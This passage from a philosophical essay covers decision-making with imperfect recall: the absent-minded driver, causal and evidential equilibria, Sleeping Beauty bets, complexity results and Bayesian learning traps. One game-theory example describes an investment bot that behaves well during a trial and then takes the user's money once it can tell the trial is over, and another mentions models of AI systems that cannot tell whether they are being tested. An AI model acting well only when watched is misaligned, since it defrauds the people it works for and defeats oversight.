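Piccione and Rubinstein are not convinced that a change at one junction should count as a one-off. The driver will face identical circumstances at the other junction, so if he decides to act differently here, he might expect to do so there too. They find some appeal in both assumptions and don't think either is always right. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, prefer the causal assumption, under which a change at one junction leaves the other as it was. They note that it particularly suits an organization whose members share a goal but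 can't communicate. If a different employee were on duty at each junction, each really could change only one act.

### A driver who always leaves too early

The causal rule lets the driver keep the best policy, but it can also let him keep a bad one. Wei Dai gives an example in the discussion of Demski's essay *CDT=EDT=UDT*. The road is the same, but now the first exit is worth 1, the second is worth 0, and passing both is worth 2. If the driver continues with probability p:

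value of the policy = (1 − p) + 2p² = 1 − p + 2p²

He should always continue, which is worth 2. But suppose he is certain that he always exits. Then he must be at the first junction, because he would never have reached the second. If he exits, he gets 1, and if he continues, he expects to exit at the second junction and get 0, so he exits.

The table shows that continuing looks better the more likely he is to do it. The last two columns give the value of each act at a junction, assuming he follows his policy at the other one.

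| Probability of continuing | Value of the policy | Credence in first junction | Exit now | Continue now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.875 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

Three policies pass the causal test: always exiting, always continuing, and continuing with probability 1/4. The last is the worst policy he could choose. If his probability of continuing starts below 1/4, exiting looks better and he has a reason to lower it further, while if it starts above 1/4, he has a reason to raise it.

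Dai calls the reasoning behind always exiting "obviously crazy". The driver knows he would get 2 by continuing at every junction, and he is free to do so. Yet he exits because he expects to exit at the next junction, where his situation would be exactly the same as it is now.

A causal theorist can answer that the theory doesn't tell the driver to adopt this policy. If he plans his journey in the bar, he will choose to always continue, and at each junction he will find that continuing is worth 2 and exiting only 0.5. Aumann and colleagues think he can coordinate his acts only at the planning stage, because he is absent-minded. His calculation on the road is also correct given what he believes, since if he is going to exit at the next junction, continuing past this one will get him nothing.

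This is a good answer for a driver who planned well, but it doesn't help one who set out with the wrong expectation or never had a chance to plan. In an earlier post, *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Dai asks why the driver shouldn't recalculate the best plan at each junction and follow it. Under the causal rule, he can do this only if he expects to do the same at the other junction. A driver who is certain he will exit next time can calculate that the best plan is worth 2 and still conclude that he would be wrong to continue now.

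I think Dai's charge has more force against this driver than against the man booking his holiday. The holidaymaker makes two different bookings, months apart, and something could influence one without influencing the other. The driver faces the same question twice with the same information, so any argument that persuades him at one junction should persuade him at the other. As Piccione and Rubinstein point out, it is an extra assumption that his other act would stay the same whatever he does now, and the description of the road doesn't require it.

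Lambert and colleagues accept that judging acts one at a time can leave an unrealistic equilibrium in place, and mention a game about passwords in which this arguably happens. They recommend other methods for agents with more control over their future acts. But a test that lets an agent revise its whole remaining plan can also leave a bad equilibrium in place. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example, without absent-mindedness, in which no such revision improves on an inferior policy from any point the agent reaches. The agent still takes its past decisions as given, and its beliefs about where it is depend on them.

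### Why the best policy always passes

Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* proves a general result about the causal test. "CDT+SIA" is causal decision theory with the self-indication assumption, which here gives the thirder's credences. In Taylor's setting, the world passes through a series of states, and in each state the agent observes something and acts. The agent has no memory beyond its current observation.

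An agent may not know which state it is in after an observation. Taylor has it weight each possible state by how many times it should expect to visit that state under its policy. A policy passes Taylor's test if, after every observation, the agent thinks each act the policy might choose is at least as good as any other, assuming it follows the policy everywhere else. Taylor proves that the best policy ex ante always passes.

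To see why, suppose a policy fails. After some observation, it gives some probability to act A, although the agent would judge act B to be better. Move a small amount of probability, ε, from A to B. The agent will occasionally do B where it would have done A. It is far less likely to do so twice in one run, since the chance of that is roughly proportional to ε². If ε is small enough, we can ignore those runs, and then:

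change in value ≈ ε × sum over states of [expected visits × (value of B there − value of A there)]

The sum includes only the states in which the agent would make this observation. The agent's credences are proportional to its expected visits, so the sum is positive whenever B looks better to the agent. A small shift towards B therefore improves the policy, so the policy wasn't the best one.

We can check the formula on the original driver. He expects to visit the first junction once and the second p times. Continuing is better than exiting by 4 − 3p at the first junction and worse by 3 at the second. Weighting these differences by the expected visits gives (4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p, which is the slope of the curve he drew up in the bar. The slope is zero at the best policy, which is why he was indifferent between exiting and continuing.

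The argument doesn't work in reverse, because a policy can pass the test if every small change makes it worse, even when some large change would make it better. If Dai's driver always exits, continuing with probability ε changes the value by −ε + 2ε², which is negative until ε reaches 1/2. To do better, the holidaymaker would have to change his responses to two observations together, but the test checks each response separately.

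As a commenter on Taylor's post points out, Piccione and Rubinstein had already used the same method to prove a version of the theorem for forgetful agents. The theorem requires that the agent can randomize. If the original driver can only exit or continue, neither policy passes the test, because whichever one he adopts, he would rather do the other. The theorem also assumes that the agent's information divides its decision points into separate groups. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board drops this assumption and finds a case in which the best policy fails the test. A driver's information would violate the assumption if he would recognize the first junction but couldn't tell at the second which one he had reached. His evidence would be opaque in much the same way as the evidence of the visitor looking at the red wall.

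Taylor's theorem also covers some prediction problems, if the predictor runs a copy of the agent. In Newcomb's problem, the agent then can't tell whether it is the original or the copy. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calculates what a causal agent should do if it gives each possibility a credence of 1/2. If it is the copy, taking only the closed box causes the predictor to put $1 million there. If it is the original, leaving the open box costs it $1,000. Taking only the closed box is therefore better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so the causal agent does that instead of taking both boxes as it ordinarily would.

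They extend the approach to many predictors that don't literally run copies of the agent, by giving the agent some credence that it is, in effect, part of the prediction. The best policy ex ante is again one that a causal agent could follow. The method requires the prediction to vary smoothly with the agent's policy. When the prediction jumps, there are some problems where no reasonable self-locating beliefs would let a causal agent follow the best policy.

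### Finding an equilibrium and finding the best policy

We can picture each policy as a point on a landscape, with its value as the height. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) proves that a policy passes the causal test with thirder beliefs exactly when it satisfies the standard first-order conditions for a maximum. The highest point satisfies them, but so do lower peaks and some points that aren't peaks. A computer can look for such a policy by repeatedly taking small steps uphill. If it starts with Dai's driver continuing a tenth of the time, it will end at the policy of always exiting.

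An agent may still have to settle for this method. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues 2024) shows that a computer can find a single agent's causal equilibrium, to moderate precision, in time that grows manageably with the size of the problem. Finding out whether any policy reaches a given value is NP-hard, so an efficient general method for it would also solve thousands of other problems with no known efficient solution. An agent with limited computing power can therefore often check that its decisions fit together without being able to find out whether a much better combination exists.

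Tewolde and colleagues also show that the loss has no upper limit. Suppose the holiday in Athens is worth M instead of 2. If the man is certain that he always books Berlin, he expects nothing from a single booking for Athens, however large M is. So he keeps getting 1 when he could have had M. Tewolde and colleagues point out that the same thing happens to teams whose members want the same outcome but choose separately.

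But Berlin is the better booking only while his credence that he books Athens at the other time is below 1/(1 + M). If Athens is worth 1,000, a credence of just over one in a thousand is enough to make it the better booking. So an agent is likely to miss a large prize only if it has almost no doubt about its own behaviour.

A costly mismatch makes the trap harder to escape. Suppose that having a flight and a hotel in different cities costs him M instead of leaving him with nothing. Berlin is then the better booking whenever his credence in Athens is below

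(1 + M) ÷ (1 + 3M)

which is always more than 1/3. With M at 1,000 and a credence of 0.3 that his other booking is for Athens, he values a booking for Athens at −400 and one for Berlin at about −299. He chooses Berlin despite having serious doubts about whether he chose it before.

In some problems, an agent can be sure that its equilibrium isn't too bad. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, adapt a method from research on the "price of anarchy", which measures how much a group loses when its members each pursue their own interests instead of coordinating. They treat the agent's separate decisions as the members of the group. The method applies if there is some good policy that the agent can usefully adopt one decision at a time, whatever it is doing elsewhere. More exactly, for any current policy, they require:

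average value after switching one decision ≥ λ × best possible value − μ × current value

The average gives each decision equal weight, and λ and μ are fixed numbers that depend on the problem. In an equilibrium, no single switch improves on the current value, so the left side can't be larger than the current value. Rearranging gives:

value of the equilibrium ≥ λ ÷ (1 + μ) × best possible value

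For the original holiday, λ = 1/2 and μ = 1 satisfy the condition, so every equilibrium must be worth at least 0.5, a quarter of the best value. The worst equilibrium is worth 2/3. As Athens becomes more valuable, the fraction that the formula can guarantee shrinks towards zero, because switching one booking to Athens does no good while the other is for Berlin. The guarantee is useful only when changing one decision alone brings a reasonable share of the benefit.

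An agent that reviews its decisions one at a time can therefore discover that its policy is suboptimal, but it can't confirm that it is optimal. If the original driver always continued, he would want to exit when he reached a junction, and Taylor's argument shows that exiting slightly more often would improve his policy. The man who books Berlin twice finds nothing to correct at either booking, and he has to compare whole holidays to see that another would be better.

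## What allows an agent to coordinate with itself

Even after the man sees that Athens is the better trip, he will book Berlin in January if he still expects to book Berlin in March. To switch to Athens, he needs some reason to think that if he books it in January, he will also book it in March.

### Letting one choice stand for several

Dai's driver, who always exits because he expects to exit at the next junction, is easier to help. Suppose he reasons evidentially, treating his choice at this junction as evidence that he makes the same choice at any junction that looks like it. He then continues, because continuing is evidence that he always continues, which is worth 2, while exiting is evidence that he always exits, which is worth 1.

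This works in general when the agent has only one kind of observation to respond to and holds the halfer's credences. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* sets out the underlying result, which it credits partly to Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. For each possible response to an observation, an evidential halfer calculates:

value of the response = sum over histories containing the observation of [prior probability of the history given that response × its utility] ÷ prior probability of making the observation

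The agent's response can't affect whether it makes the observation, so the divisor is the same for every response. The response also can't affect histories in which the observation never occurs. The agent therefore ranks its responses as it would have ex ante, holding its responses to other observations fixed. If there are no other observations, it finds the best policy.

Sleeping Beauty's credences, like the absent-minded driver's, have to suit the way she makes decisions. Christopher Hitchcock shows this with a set of bets. On Sunday, before she sleeps, a bookmaker sells her a ticket for 15 that pays 30 if the coin lands tails. Each time she wakes, he sells her a ticket for 10 that pays 20 if it landed heads. If she is a halfer and reasons causally, she considers every price fair. After heads she loses 15 and wins 10, and after tails she wins 15 and loses 10 twice, so she loses 5 overall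 in both cases.

A halfer who reasons evidentially refuses the later tickets. If the coin landed tails, buying one now means buying one on both days, so she values buying at 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −5. A thirder who reasons causally also refuses, because she values it at 1/3 × 10 − 2/3 × 10, or about −3.3. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, explains why they agree. Both buy only if this sum is positive:

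sum over coin results of [prior credence × number of wakings × gain per ticket]

A causal thirder accounts for the number of wakings in her credences, and an evidential halfer accounts for it in the payoffs. Rachael Briggs proved in 2010 that both avoid sure losses in problems like this. A causal halfer ignores the number, and an evidential thirder counts it twice. Suppose each ticket loses 10 after heads and wins 4 after tails. Buying at every waking is worth 1/2 × −10 + 1/2 × 8 = −1, but an evidential thirder values it at 1/3 × −10 + 2/3 × 8 = 2.

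Betting arguments therefore can't settle whether Beauty should be a halfer until we know how she should choose. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer by arguing that causal decision theory doesn't suit Beauty's problem. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* compares Beauty to someone playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against a clone. Each player can open a box or leave it shut. Opening is better for each player whatever the other does, but each expects to lose $10 if both open and to break even if neither does. A causal theorist opens the box even against a clone, while an evidential theorist leaves it shut.

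Causal thirders have their own guarantee. According to *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), they avoid certain kinds of sure loss as long as, among other things, none of their bets affects the outcome of another. This guarantee doesn't cover the holidaymaker, whose bookings do affect each other, since a flight to Athens is worth nothing unless the hotel is there too.

### How the tests are related

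A policy is an evidential equilibrium if the agent can't do better by changing its response to any one observation, assuming that it makes the change every time that observation occurs. The best policy is always an evidential equilibrium, because no policy is better, including those that differ from it in one response. Every evidential equilibrium is also a causal equilibrium because, by Taylor's argument, a small shift in probabilities would improve any response that failed the causal test.

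Neither statement is true in reverse. Tewolde and colleagues describe a driver on a road with three identical exits who gets 6 for taking the third and nothing otherwise. If his policy is to always exit, the causal test gives him no reason to continue, because he expects to leave at the second exit and get nothing there. But if he continues with probability p at every exit, his policy is worth 6p²(1 − p), which is positive for any p between 0 and 1 and reaches its maximum of 8/9 when p is 2/3. Always exiting therefore passes the causal test, even though continuing with any small probability at every exit would be better.

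| Policy | Causal test | Evidential test | Best policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-exit driver always exits | Passes | Fails | No |
| Holidaymaker books Berlin twice | Passes | Passes | No |
| Holidaymaker books Athens twice | Passes | Passes | Yes |

The two tests differ only when the same observation can occur more than once in a single run. The holidaymaker knows whether it is January or March, so this kind of evidential reasoning doesn't help him. It would help only if he treated a decision made on one observation as evidence about a decision made on another.

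### When different observations go together

It seems reasonable for him to do so. Conitzer remarks that if we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we should also expect her to be kind to people on her right. If the holidaymaker goes about both bookings the same way, choosing Athens in March is evidence that he chose it in January. If he is sure the bookings match, Athens is worth 2 and Berlin 1, so he books Athens.

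But Conitzer shows that the same assumption can cost Beauty money. In his version, she wakes on both days, and on Tuesday she remembers nothing of Monday. One coin flip determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Before the experiment, a bookmaker sells her a ticket for 20 that pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her a ticket for 24 that pays 33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite colour to Monday's.

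| Monday | Tuesday | First ticket | Later tickets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Grey | 22 | −24 | −2 |
| White | Black | −20 | 9 + 9 | −2 |
| Black | White | −20 | 9 + 9 | −2 |
| Black | Grey | 22 | −24 | −2 |

The first ticket has an expected gain of 1, so she buys it. When she wakes in a white room, three of the four cases remain. Halfers and thirders agree that these cases are equally likely, because each contains exactly one white room. Her credence that the other room is black is therefore 2/3. An evidential theorist thinks that if she buys here, she also buys in the black room, so she values buying at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4. She buys, and by the same reasoning she buys in a black room, so she is certain to lose 2. A causal theorist counts only the present ticket, values it at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2, and refuses it.

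The evidential theorist goes wrong because seeing the white room leads her to exclude the case in which she wakes in a black room and then a grey one. That is the only case in which buying in a black room loses money. She therefore counts the gains from her black-room purchases without the losses.

Beauty could avoid the loss by denying that what she does in a white room tells her anything about what she would do in a black one. Conitzer finds this unappealing, and he can specify that a brain scan has shown her that room colour doesn't influence her decisions. His argument also works if she is only 99 per cent confident that she would choose the same way in both rooms. It doesn't depend on amnesia, since he can replace her with two psychological twins who share a bank account and can't communicate. The bookmaker doesn't need secret information, because he could undergo the same memory loss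 and still make the offers.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* doesn't accept that betting losses like these refute evidential reasoning. But they are at least a serious problem for the holidaymaker's escape, which relies on the same kind of link between different observations. An updateless agent can accept the link and still avoid the loss, because it doesn't exclude any of the four cases before choosing. It values buying in both coloured rooms at 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3, so it refuses.

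### What memory can do

Berker and colleagues measure how much full memory would help a forgetful agent by the value of recall, which is what the agent would get if it remembered everything it had known and done, divided by what it gets with its actual memory. Full memory would give the original driver 4 instead of 4/3, so his value of recall is 3.

If the agent always finds its best policy, memory can help for only two reasons. One is that the agent may meet the same observation repeatedly, as the driver does. Berker and colleagues give the example of Lenny, who must choose left for the first half of a series of rounds and right for the rest, while someone resets his memory after each round. With ten rounds, he can do no better than choose at random, which gives him a 1/1,024 chance of success. The other reason is that the agent may forget a chance event. Dory sees which of several equally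 likely options has come up and must name it twice, but she has forgotten it by the second time. With ten options, her chance of success is 1/10. With full memory, both would be certain to succeed.

The holiday problem has neither feature, so memory can't improve on the payoff of 2 that the man could already have had. Memory could still help him get that payoff, but it isn't guaranteed to. Suppose he can look at his plane ticket in March. In January he might still expect to book a hotel in Berlin whichever city is on the ticket. A flight to Athens would then be worth nothing, so he books a flight to Berlin. He therefore never holds a ticket to Athens, which is the only situation in which he would discover that his expectation was absurd.

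More memory can even create a trap of this kind, as Berker and colleagues show. In a case with the same structure as theirs, a woman books a ticket in the morning for either a film she would love, worth 10, or a dull one, worth 1. In the evening she either goes to the film or stays at home, which is worth 0. If she forgets which film she booked, going is better in either case, so her only equilibrium is to book the good film and see it. If she remembers, there is a second equilibrium, in which she books the dull film because she expects that she would stay at home if she had a ticket for the good one. Her expectation is silly, but neither the causal nor the evidential test rules it out, because she never has that ticket.

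Lambert and colleagues proposed a stricter version of the causal test, and Berker and colleagues add a matching version of the evidential test. Roughly, both require the agent to respond well even in situations it would reach only by mistake. If the woman might press the wrong button when booking, she has to consider what she would do with a ticket for the good film. She would go, so she should book it. For an agent with full memory, only the best policies pass the stricter tests. For an agent whose memory improves only partly, these tests can still admit a new equilibrium worse than the old one.

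When other people respond to the agent, memory can also worsen the best outcome it can achieve. In an example from Berker and colleagues, Alice is deciding whether to let an investment bot called Bobble handle her money after a free trial. If Bobble can't tell whether the trial is over, cheating could expose it before it has any money to take, so it cooperates throughout and Alice can trust it. If it can remember, it will behave well during the trial and then take her money. Alice foresees this and declines, so both are worse off than if Bobble couldn't remember.

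### Remembering a coin or a plan

An agent may need to remember very little to coordinate with itself. Tewolde and colleagues describe a forgetful footballer taking a penalty. She chooses left or right before the whistle, forgets her choice, and chooses again just before she kicks. She can score only if the two choices match and the goalkeeper dives the other way. If she always picks the same side, he will learn to dive there. If she picks at random each time, her choices match half the time and he dives the wrong way on half of those kicks, so she scores a quarter of the time.

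If the footballer could toss a coin once and remember the result, she could choose left both times after heads and right both times after tails, and she would score half the time. Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, distinguish choosing a whole plan at random from randomizing again at each decision. The difference matters to the footballer, though it wouldn't matter to an agent with perfect memory. Tewolde and colleagues exclude the single toss from her game because using it would require memory.

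A shared signal helps only if the agent expects to act on it. The holidaymaker could leave himself a note saying "Athens" and read it before each booking, but ignoring the note and booking Berlin both times would still be an equilibrium.

An agent can do without a signal if it can work out the best plan afresh each time and follow it, but Halpern and Pass point out that this fails when two plans are equally good. In a symmetrical version of a puzzle by Piccione and Rubinstein, an agent sees a coin land and can stop and collect 2, or carry on. If it carries on, it forgets the result and has to guess it, gaining 3 if it is right and losing 6 if it is wrong. A good plan is to stop after heads, carry on after tails, and always guess tails, which is worth 2.5 on average. Swapping heads and tails gives another plan worth the same. An agent that has forgotten which plan it chose can't work out which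 one it was, and a wrong guess loses twice as much as a right one gains. Halpern and Pass suggest that a prudent agent might always stop.

The original puzzle, in which the payoffs aren't symmetrical, also shows why changing plans halfway can be a mistake. A correct guess of tails gains 4 and a wrong one loses 6, while a correct guess of heads gains 3 and a wrong one loses 2. The best plan is still to stop after heads, and to carry on after tails and guess tails, which is worth 3 on average. But when the agent sees heads, it would like to carry on and guess heads, since that gains 3 and stopping gains only 2. If it then forgets that it changed its mind, it will guess tails and lose 6. It can benefit from the new plan only by remembering the change, which the problem was meant to rule out.

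### Settling for small improvements

An agent could also work out all its decisions before making any of them. This is easy with two bookings, but with hundreds the agent has to find out whether any policy reaches a target value, which is NP-hard.

If we allow a small margin of error, that problem is NP-complete, which means that it is NP-hard but we can quickly check any proposed policy. Tewolde and colleagues observe that lowering our standards doesn't remove the difficulty. With payoffs between 0 and 1, it is still NP-hard to tell apart problems in which some policy reaches the target and those in which every policy falls at least 0.1 short.

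A rough causal equilibrium is much easier to find, but finding one to high precision is CLS-complete. CLS (continuous local search) contains problems that one can solve by improving a candidate solution in small steps. A solution always exists and each step is easy to calculate, but reaching a solution may take an enormous number of steps. A CLS-complete problem is as hard as any in the class. Computer scientists consider this good evidence that no fast method exists, although they don't expect problems in CLS to be as hard as NP-complete ones.

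An agent can therefore have good reason to settle for local improvement without any assurance that the outcome is good. But these are worst-case results, so they don't show that local improvement usually turns out badly.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, tested this on 61 problems, including models of AI systems that can't tell whether they are being tested. A commercial program that guarantees the best policy finished on only 28 per cent of them. Methods that improve a policy step by step handled much larger problems, and they reached the best value in the reported cases where it was known. But on one randomly generated problem, typical runs of these methods ended between 0.55 and 0.65, while the commercial program found a policy worth 0.69 without finishing. Tewolde and colleagues also built a problem in which all the step-by-step methods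 end up arbitrarily far below the best policy.

An agent that plans beforehand can also try several starting points. Dai's driver climbs to the bad policy only from starting probabilities below 1/4, so if he picks ten starting points at random, the chance that all of them lead there is about one in a million. If he waits to decide until he is on the road, he can start only from the expectations he already has.

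### Keeping to a plan

An agent that has found a good plan still has to carry it out. Edward McClennen and David Gauthier defended resolute choice, the view that it can be rational to carry out a plan because one has adopted it, even when one would choose differently if one considered the next step afresh. Gauthier added that the plan must leave the agent better off than if it had had no such plan. A resolute hitchhiker pays the driver who rescued him, since he is better off in town, even after paying, than if she had left him in the desert.

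The holidaymaker needs less resolve than the hitchhiker, who has to give up £1,000 when paying no longer benefits him. Booking Athens twice is already an equilibrium, so once the holidaymaker expects to follow that plan, each booking is his best choice by ordinary standards. He only has to remember his resolution and find it credible enough to change what he expects to do.

He could also bind himself. Suppose that in January he arranges to pay a penalty of slightly more than 1 if he books a hotel in Berlin, and that the hotel website will remind him of it in March. A Berlin hotel is then worth less than nothing to him even if he is certain that he is flying to Berlin, so he will book a hotel in Athens. Knowing this, he books the flight to Athens too and never pays the penalty. This requires no strength of will in March, but he has to see in advance that he could get stuck and have some means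 of penalizing himself.

Brian Hedden's view, time-slice rationality, holds that every basic requirement of rationality concerns how a person's attitudes and acts fit together at one time, so no one is obliged to carry out an earlier plan just because they made it. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, explains the view's appeal. Rational advice should be usable from the agent's present point of view, which may not include facts about last week. Someone who has forgotten yesterday's plan can't use the advice to follow it. An agent can use the advice to follow the plan they now believe they made, but that advice concerns only their present beliefs.

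Hedden also holds that beliefs about one's own attitudes at other times should play the same role as beliefs about other people's attitudes. So in March, the holidaymaker should treat his January booking as he would a friend's. If he believes it was for Berlin, he should book Berlin too. He has done nothing irrational at either time, although he ends up with a holiday he likes less than one he could have had.

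Many people will feel that something has gone wrong, and Doody tries to explain such reactions without assuming that rationality requires consistency over time. In one of his cases, a game-show contestant chooses between two boxes, one containing a beach holiday and the other a skiing holiday. She puts a $50 voucher in the beach box, then changes her mind and takes the skiing box. In another case, she puts the voucher in the box that probably contains the holiday she prefers, learns that a die roll has put that holiday in the other box, and takes that box instead. She forgoes $50 in both cases, but seems irrational only in the first.

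Doody's explanation is that people want to tell flattering but plausible stories about themselves. The first contestant could have taken the beach holiday and looked like someone who knew what she wanted all along, while the second had no way to hide her bad luck. People can't help caring about such stories, so they have a reason to act consistently with what they did before. Doody leaves open whether any further requirements apply across time.

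This gives time-slice theorists a way to explain why people keep to plans, but it doesn't favour good plans over bad ones. A man who has been to Berlin every year can tell a coherent story about going again. To break the pattern, he needs a reason to think that January's choice was different.

Time-slice rationality doesn't settle whether he can have one, since he could regard his January self as another person who is also a twin and thinks as he does. Evidential and causal theorists disagree about what he may conclude from the resemblance. An evidential theorist lets his credence about which flight he booked in January vary with the hotel he is considering now. A causal theorist holds that credence fixed while he compares the two hotels, because nothing he does in March can change the flight.

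In this case they may still reach the same answer. If he booked the flight on an impulse, he can learn little about it from his careful reasoning in March. But if he knows that he thought just as carefully about the booking in January, then finding the argument for Athens persuasive now gives him some evidence that he found it persuasive then. Once his credence that he is flying to Athens rises above 1/3, even the causal theorist will tell him to book a hotel there.

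## Whether further learning frees an agent from a bad equilibrium

A man who takes such a trip every year could also hope to escape the bad equilibrium by learning. Agents stay in bad equilibria because of their beliefs, and a Bayesian expects its beliefs to improve with more evidence.

### Confidence in reaching the truth

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the main result behind this hope in 1962. If an agent's prior gives some credence to the true hypothesis about what produces its observations, then with probability 1 its predictions come to match the true probabilities. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that this holds even if the world changes over time, as long as the hypothesis describes the changes. The agent's total prediction error over all time, by a standard measure, also can't on average exceed the negative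 natural logarithm of its initial credence in the truth. If that credence is one in a thousand, the limit is about 6.9.

The agent watching the fair coin didn't meet this condition, because it gave the truth no credence. Gordon Belot objects that Bayesians are too confident even when they do meet it. Suppose someone is listening to a transmitter that sends either a pulse or nothing each second, and she wants to know whether it will eventually go silent for good. A long enough silence makes her confident that it has, and then another pulse shows that it hadn't. If the pauses are always long enough, she could keep making this mistake forever.

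In a topological sense, nearly all infinite records mislead her in this way, since the rest form a meagre set. Yet her prior assigns probability zero to the set of records that mislead her. She is therefore certain beforehand that she will settle on the truth, and Belot considers this certainty a kind of arrogance.

One reply is that topological size is a poor guide to probability. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads approaches one half with probability 1, yet the sequences in which this happens form a meagre set. Nobody thinks it arrogant to expect such a sequence. This reply weakens Belot's argument but doesn't defeat it, because the person tossing the coin knows it is fair, while the listener's certainty comes only from her prior. Brian Weatherson thinks the argument succeeds against Bayesians with exact credences, but not against those who allow a credence to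 be a range.

*Bayesian Humility* (2022) replies that the argument has no force against Bayesians who reject countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their probabilities. Someone who rejects this rule can think that an infinite lottery will have a winner while giving each ticket probability zero. The convergence theorems rely on the rule, so a Bayesian who rejects it may doubt that she will reach the truth. But she may then violate the reflection principle even though she conditionalizes.

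### Giving up too soon

Belot's listener hears the same signals whatever she believes, but an agent that acts on its beliefs affects what evidence it gets, so it can fail in a simpler way.

Each day, an agent chooses between a safe option worth 0.45 and an untried one that pays either 1 or nothing. It starts by thinking every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. Conditionalization then gives:

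estimated success rate = (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

The first estimate of the new option's success rate is 1/2, so an agent that cares only about today's payoff tries it. If it fails, the estimate drops to 1/3 and the agent goes back to the safe option. Taking the safe option reveals nothing about the new one, so the estimate stays at 1/3 and the agent never tries again. If the true success rate is 0.8, the agent gets stuck on the first day with probability 0.2. It can also succeed at first and give up after later failures, which brings the total chance of getting stuck to just under 0.25. Once stuck, it earns 0.35 less per day on average than it would from the new option.

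The agent updated correctly, since 1/3 is the right estimate for its evidence, but it was short-sighted. A patient agent would also count the value of information, because one success might lead to many good days. If it values each day 90 per cent as much as the day before, it will try again after one failure. After two failures, its estimate is 1/4 and it gives up permanently. If the true success rate is 0.8, it has a 4 per cent chance of starting with two failures.

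Michael Rothschild proved in 1974 that patience doesn't eliminate this problem. He studied a shop that experiments with two prices to find out which is more profitable. Even if the shop experiments optimally by its own credences, it may settle on the worse price forever. Greater patience makes this less likely, but the risk remains as long as the shop values later profits less than earlier ones. After enough bad luck, the shop expects another trial to cost more than the information would be worth.

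A patient agent could foresee this risk and accept it. It would endorse its policy beforehand, and still endorse it after giving up.

### A fear that evidence cannot correct

Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that an agent can get stuck without any bad luck. It studies AIXI, an idealized agent that conditionalizes on what it observes and chooses the acts with the highest expected future reward. AIXI gives some credence to every computable environment it might be in, so it meets the condition in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem when its actual environment is computable.

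Their construction works for any policy that a computer can follow, such as staying in a dull job. They add a hypothesis that the world will behave as the agent already expects while it follows the policy, but will never give it any reward again if it departs from the policy. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and the agent gives this hypothesis a credence of 10/11 and its ordinary expectations the remaining 1/11. While the agent follows the policy, both predict the same observations, so no evidence changes these credences. The agent expects at most 1/11 from leaving, so it will stay as long as it expects more than that from the policy, even if leaving would in fact bring 1.

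An agent that only makes predictions recovers from a bad prior after a limited number of mistakes. AIXI may never recover, because it is guaranteed to learn only the value of the actions it takes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes two other bad priors. One makes all actions seem equally good to an agent that cares only about a fixed number of steps, and the other stops a version of AIXI with limited computing power from acting at all.

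The frightening prior gives some credence to every computable environment, which is all that the hopeful theorem requires. A Bayesian who objects that no sensible agent would start with such a strange prior therefore needs another standard for what makes a prior reasonable. For AIXI, the prior depends on the choice of a reference computer, and Leike and Hutter see no agreement on which choice is natural.

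### Learning with a wrong model

An agent can have plenty of evidence about every relevant quantity and still misinterpret it. Suppose a teacher decides each week whether to supervise her class or trust the pupils to work alone. She can see how hard they work in either case, but wrongly believes that her choice doesn't affect their chance of working hard. They work hard in 80 per cent of the weeks when she trusts them and 40 per cent of the weeks when she supervises. A week of trust is worth 10 to her if they work hard and nothing if they don't, while a week of supervision is worth 6 either way. She therefore trusts them only if she thinks their chance of working hard is above 60 per cent.

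If she trusts them, she comes to think they work hard 80 per cent of the time, and she keeps trusting them. If she supervises them, she comes to think they work hard only 40 per cent of the time. She then expects trusting them to yield 4 a week, so she keeps supervising and gets 6 when she could have had 8.

Each pattern is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, a concept that Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced in 2016. In such an equilibrium, the agent's act is best according to some belief that gives weight only to the hypotheses that best fit the observations the act produces. These hypotheses need only fit better than the others she considers possible, and all the hypotheses she considers may be false.

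Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, identify which of these equilibria can last. They prove that if an agent, however patient, settles on one act, that act must be a uniform Berk–Nash equilibrium, meaning it is best under every belief that gives weight only to the best-fitting hypotheses.

The two false hypotheses about the fair coin show why the stronger condition matters. Suppose the agent has to bet on heads or tails at even odds on each toss. Betting on heads is best if the coin lands heads 2/3 of the time, but the hypothesis that it lands heads only 1/3 of the time fits the tosses equally well and makes tails the better bet. Betting on heads is therefore a Berk–Nash equilibrium but not a uniform one. The agent's credences swing between the two hypotheses, so it never settles on one bet.

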